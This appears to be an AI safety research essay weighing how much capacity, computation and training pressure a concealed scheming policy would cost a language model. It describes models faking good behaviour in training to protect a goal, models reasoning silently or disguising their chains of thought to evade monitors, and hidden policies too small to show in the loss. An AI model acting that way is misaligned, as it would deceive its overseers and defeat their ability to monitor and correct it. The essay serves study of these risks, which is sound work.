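In the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted to their multilingual models, the part of the loss due to limited parameters is proportional to 1/N^α, where N is the number of parameters and α is about 0.45. If a second policy takes a fraction f of the parameters away from the host's ordinary work, this part of the loss rises by a factor of

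1/(1 − f)^α.

An unrelated second model as large as the first would take half the parameters. This gives a factor of about 1.37, the same as doubling the number of languages with no sharing. A second competence as closely related to the first as another language would give a factor of only about 1.08.

A behaviour that only redirects the host's existing abilities might need just a small adapter. Rank-1 adapters on every layer of an eight-billion-parameter model have, in total, about 0.04% as many parameters as the model. Taking that share of parameters from the host would increase the size-dependent part of its loss by about 0.018%.

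To see what these factors do to the total, suppose that a model's loss is 2, of which 0.1 comes from limited parameters.

| What the second policy resembles | Rise in the loss from limited parameters | Total loss | Extra parameters needed to undo the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated model of the same size | 37% | 2.037 | 100% |
| Another language | 8% | 2.008 | 18% |
| A redirection of existing abilities | 0.018% | 2.000018 | 0.04% |

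An unrelated model one hundredth the size of its host would fall between the last two rows, at about 0.45%.

The fits for individual languages give values of α from 0.16 to 0.64. Over that range, a full-size unrelated model would raise the size-dependent loss by 12% to 56%, and an adapter-sized policy by 0.006% to 0.026%. The increase from the full-size model is always about 2,000 times larger, so the uncertainty in α matters far less than whether the second policy is treated as a full-size unrelated model or an adapter-sized one.

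In the same fit, adding a second language lowers the loss from limited text by about 3%, a benefit the 8% also leaves out. A policy that never ran in training would take up capacity without providing that benefit.

### Which comparison fits a schemer

Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a kind of network for which redirection is the natural comparison. They call it a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches through possible plans for ones that serve a goal. They expect training to favour such networks when tasks vary widely, and illustrate this with a simple model. Training has P bits of "optimization power" to spend on N kinds of task. It can spend them on tuning the network's response to each kind separately, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that contributes x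 bits to every task. Each kind of task then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

With 1,000 bits and 100 kinds of task, tuning alone gives each kind 10 bits. If a search procedure takes up 500 bits and contributes 20 bits to each kind, tuning with the remaining 500 bits adds 5 more, for a total of 25 each. The advantage of searching grows with the variety of tasks, because the network can reuse the same procedure on all of them.

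A general search procedure can also serve more than one goal, and a deceptive model might not need a second goal. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, a robot's developers want it to reach corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can change the robot only after the first two episodes. If it heads straight for B, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice first, it can reach B in the remaining three. The same goal and way of planning produce both behaviours, so the weights need to contain some knowledge of how training works but not a separate second policy.

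On this account, a deceptive model could even need less storage than one that has adopted its developers' goal. The deceptive model can work out parts of that goal from its surroundings each time it runs, whereas the other model must store all of it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea of a planner with a replaceable goal. They point out that networks trained as a whole for one task generally outperform networks assembled from reusable modules. A planner that could accept any goal would have to keep information that its present goal doesn't use. In their view, a network learns many context-specific rules of thumb, and "goal" is a label people give to the resulting behaviour. If so, a concealed policy would need its own rules of thumb, and its cost might be closer to that of adding another language to the network than to that of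 adding an adapter.

Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective stored inside a system may not control what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would make the system more likely to find one that exploits flaws in the classifier, such as constantly cleaning the surgical room and never operating, but it would not make the system scheme to avoid lawsuits.

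Experiments with adapters and password-locked models support the lowest of the three estimates. But most of those experiments trained models directly on examples of a particular behaviour. A schemer would have to work out for itself what to do and when, and no one has measured the smallest change that would give a model that ability.

### A host with no free room

Like Marek and colleagues' saturated model, a large model trained on enough text might have no idle weights for a second policy. Hubinger and colleagues expect selection for performance to push models this way, because a model's size limits how complex its behaviour can be, and selection will "squeeze out" as much as that size allows.

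The three estimates already allow for this objection. They assume that the host has no spare capacity, so every parameter the second policy takes would otherwise have lowered the loss. If the host had spare capacity, the cost would be lower than the table's figures.

Pressure to save space would weigh most heavily against a second policy that stores many prepared responses to situations that never arise in training. Hubinger and colleagues think it would favour general search procedures, which take up less space than the many responses they can generate. A shortage of space might therefore encourage the kind of network that could scheme with the least extra capacity.

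### The cost of deciding on every input

A policy that takes up almost no space in the weights can still need a lot of computation to run. Hubinger et al. and Carlsmith both think the computation a schemer uses for its extra reasoning could hurt its performance in training.

The size of the handicap depends on the competitor. If the competitor's goals are the same things that training rewards, it can skip all the extra reasoning. If its only goal is the reward for the current episode, it still has to reason about the training process, so it skips only deciding to scheme and watching for a chance to defect.

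How much the extra work matters depends on the length of the task. If a model first wrote 100 tokens of private deliberation, it would add 0.5% to the computation for a 20,000-token programming task, but 50% for a 200-token answer. Hubinger and colleagues accept that on complex tasks the overhead could be small compared with the computation the task requires.

A model could also deliberate during the calculations that produce its visible text. That would add no tokens, but the deliberation would have to fit within the network's layers alongside the model's ordinary computation. Belrose and Pope consider this a serious obstacle, citing evidence that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve.

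Recent models can do much more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that, in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These times are estimates of how long the problems would take people, not how long the model ran.

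The trend probably comes from general progress. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models are better at reasoning without writing it out when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and it falls as the loss falls. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. Some changes to a network's design also help. For example, a looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once, so it can take more steps of reasoning without storing more weights. draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer.

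These findings weaken the argument based on the extra computation that scheming needs at run time. Training for lower loss creates pressure against weights that do nothing useful, but it also makes a model better able to reason without writing its reasoning down. The mathematics tests gave the model one task at a time, so they don't show how much unwritten reasoning a model could spare for a second judgement while working on a hard problem. A test that set both tasks at once and measured the drop in accuracy would come closer to measuring how much scheming impairs a model's other work.

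If the deliberation were too long to do silently, a schemer would have to write it down and disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote while reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI has since found that newer models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, but struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

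*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring has in some respects become harder more quickly than AISI's researchers expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful against misbehaviour that requires long reasoning. A concealed policy that needed elaborate plans would therefore be harder to hide than one that followed a simple rule.

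### Whether training would find a second policy and keep it

In the packing experiments, an engineer trained the second model on its own examples and protected both models from interference. A concealed policy would have to arise and survive without this help.

Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it usually reaches an arrangement of weights only if the arrangements along the way also perform well. Hubinger and colleagues call this property reachability. A policy that never runs in training receives no reward, so gradient descent doesn't directly push the weights toward one.

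Their account of deception describes an indirect route. A model first acquires a goal that happens to correlate with high reward, such as collecting dust when its developers want clean floors. It then learns about its own training, perhaps because that knowledge helps it predict what tasks it will face. Finally, it behaves well to protect its goal. Each step can improve performance in training, so gradient descent could produce all three.

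That route requires the model to have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its weights, to understand that training is selecting it for some objective, and to expect the threat of modification to end. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage such long-range goals. They think the most plausible case is a task that itself requires planning across episodes.

A second policy that did arise would then have to survive further training. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight loses 0.003% of its size per step. A weight that did nothing useful in training would shrink by half in about 23,000 steps and by 95% in 100,000. A second policy with its own weights would fade in this way, but one that relied on the host's ordinary abilities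 would lose only the few weights that set it apart, because training would maintain the rest.

Later training doesn't always remove a behaviour that has stopped running. The models in *Sleeper Agents* still responded to their cue after further safety training, although such training is far shorter than pretraining. They had learned the behaviour from examples written to teach it, so the result is evidence about whether a model keeps a second policy, but not about whether training would find one without such examples.

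Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive model's goal to "crystallize" once the model optimizes fully for training performance. The goal then has almost no influence on the model's outputs, so training puts little pressure on it to change. They say it could still change through random drift or through any bias in training towards shorter or faster computations.

Carlsmith doubts that a schemer's goal would survive training intact. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions to give away, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to strengthen whatever led to better stacking. The altruist might well come to love good brickwork for its own sake, because the habits and tastes that make someone good at a job are hard to separate from their values. A schemer's long practice at behaving well could change its goal in the same way.

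A scheming model's goal could also change during training. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the observation that a model scheming to make paperclips and a model scheming to make staples would do equally well in training, so nothing would stop training from turning one into the other. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme, since its good behaviour would protect a goal other than its current one.

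A schemer therefore faces a trade-off between preserving its goal through training and saving computation at run time. If the goal helps to produce good behaviour on every input, training maintains the weights that hold it, but the model has to do the reasoning each time. If good behaviour becomes automatic, the model saves that computation, but the goal goes unused, and weight decay, drift and later updates can erode it.

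### Whether a very small cost would matter

Even an increase of 0.018% in one part of the loss could matter, because training consists of many small corrections. Carlsmith expects the disadvantages of scheming to matter most when training has little slack, meaning that it penalises even slight shortfalls in reward, but allows that they may be too small to distinguish from noise.

Whether they are lost depends on the stage of training. In the earlier example, an adapter-sized policy added 0.000018 to the loss. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the tokens are treated as independent, the standard error of the average loss over ten trillion tokens is about 0.0000006, nearly 30 times smaller than the added loss. A long pretraining run therefore provides enough data to detect the increase.

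Reinforcement learning provides far less evidence. In the run that Thinking Machines described, a model made 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 0.09 percentage points, so a policy that lowered the rate by 0.01 points would be undetectable. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 points would take 25 million attempts.

A concealed second policy may persist even if it worsens performance on the training data. Gradient descent follows the local slope from the model's current weights; it doesn't compare a schemer with an otherwise identical honest model and keep the better one. Hubinger and colleagues note that a deceptive model could be a local optimum, where every small change makes performance worse even though a very different set of weights would perform better.

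Developers would have even more trouble noticing a concealed policy's effect on loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that companies use perplexity as a common measure of progress, and publishes some of OpenAI's figures. But to detect an adapter-sized policy from perplexity, a developer would have to predict an honest model's loss to within about a thousandth of a percent.

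How much a small cost should lower an estimate of scheming depends on what else favours schemers. Carlsmith gives about a 25% chance that ordinary training would produce schemers if the AIs were goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. Much of that estimate rests on the counting argument that many goals would lead a model to behave well in training for strategic reasons, while an honest model needs a fairly specific goal. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) states that arguments of this form hold only if there is no strong reason to expect training to select the rarer kind of model. A large performance penalty for scheming would have been such a reason.

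Belrose and Pope reject the inference itself. They cite a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, so based on counting we would expect the network to fail on new problems, yet networks trained this way do generalise. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument holds even if a second policy takes up little capacity, because it concerns which networks gradient descent tends to find, regardless of how much the weights can store.

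They add that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. Password-locked models show that networks can learn abrupt switches, but those models were trained directly on a clear cue.

In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that a powerful AI would already be able to plan and deceive, so the difficulty of acquiring those abilities would be no argument against its becoming a schemer. The reader agrees that deception takes more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story. The reader counts this as evidence against scheming, but writes that its weight "might be infinitesimal".
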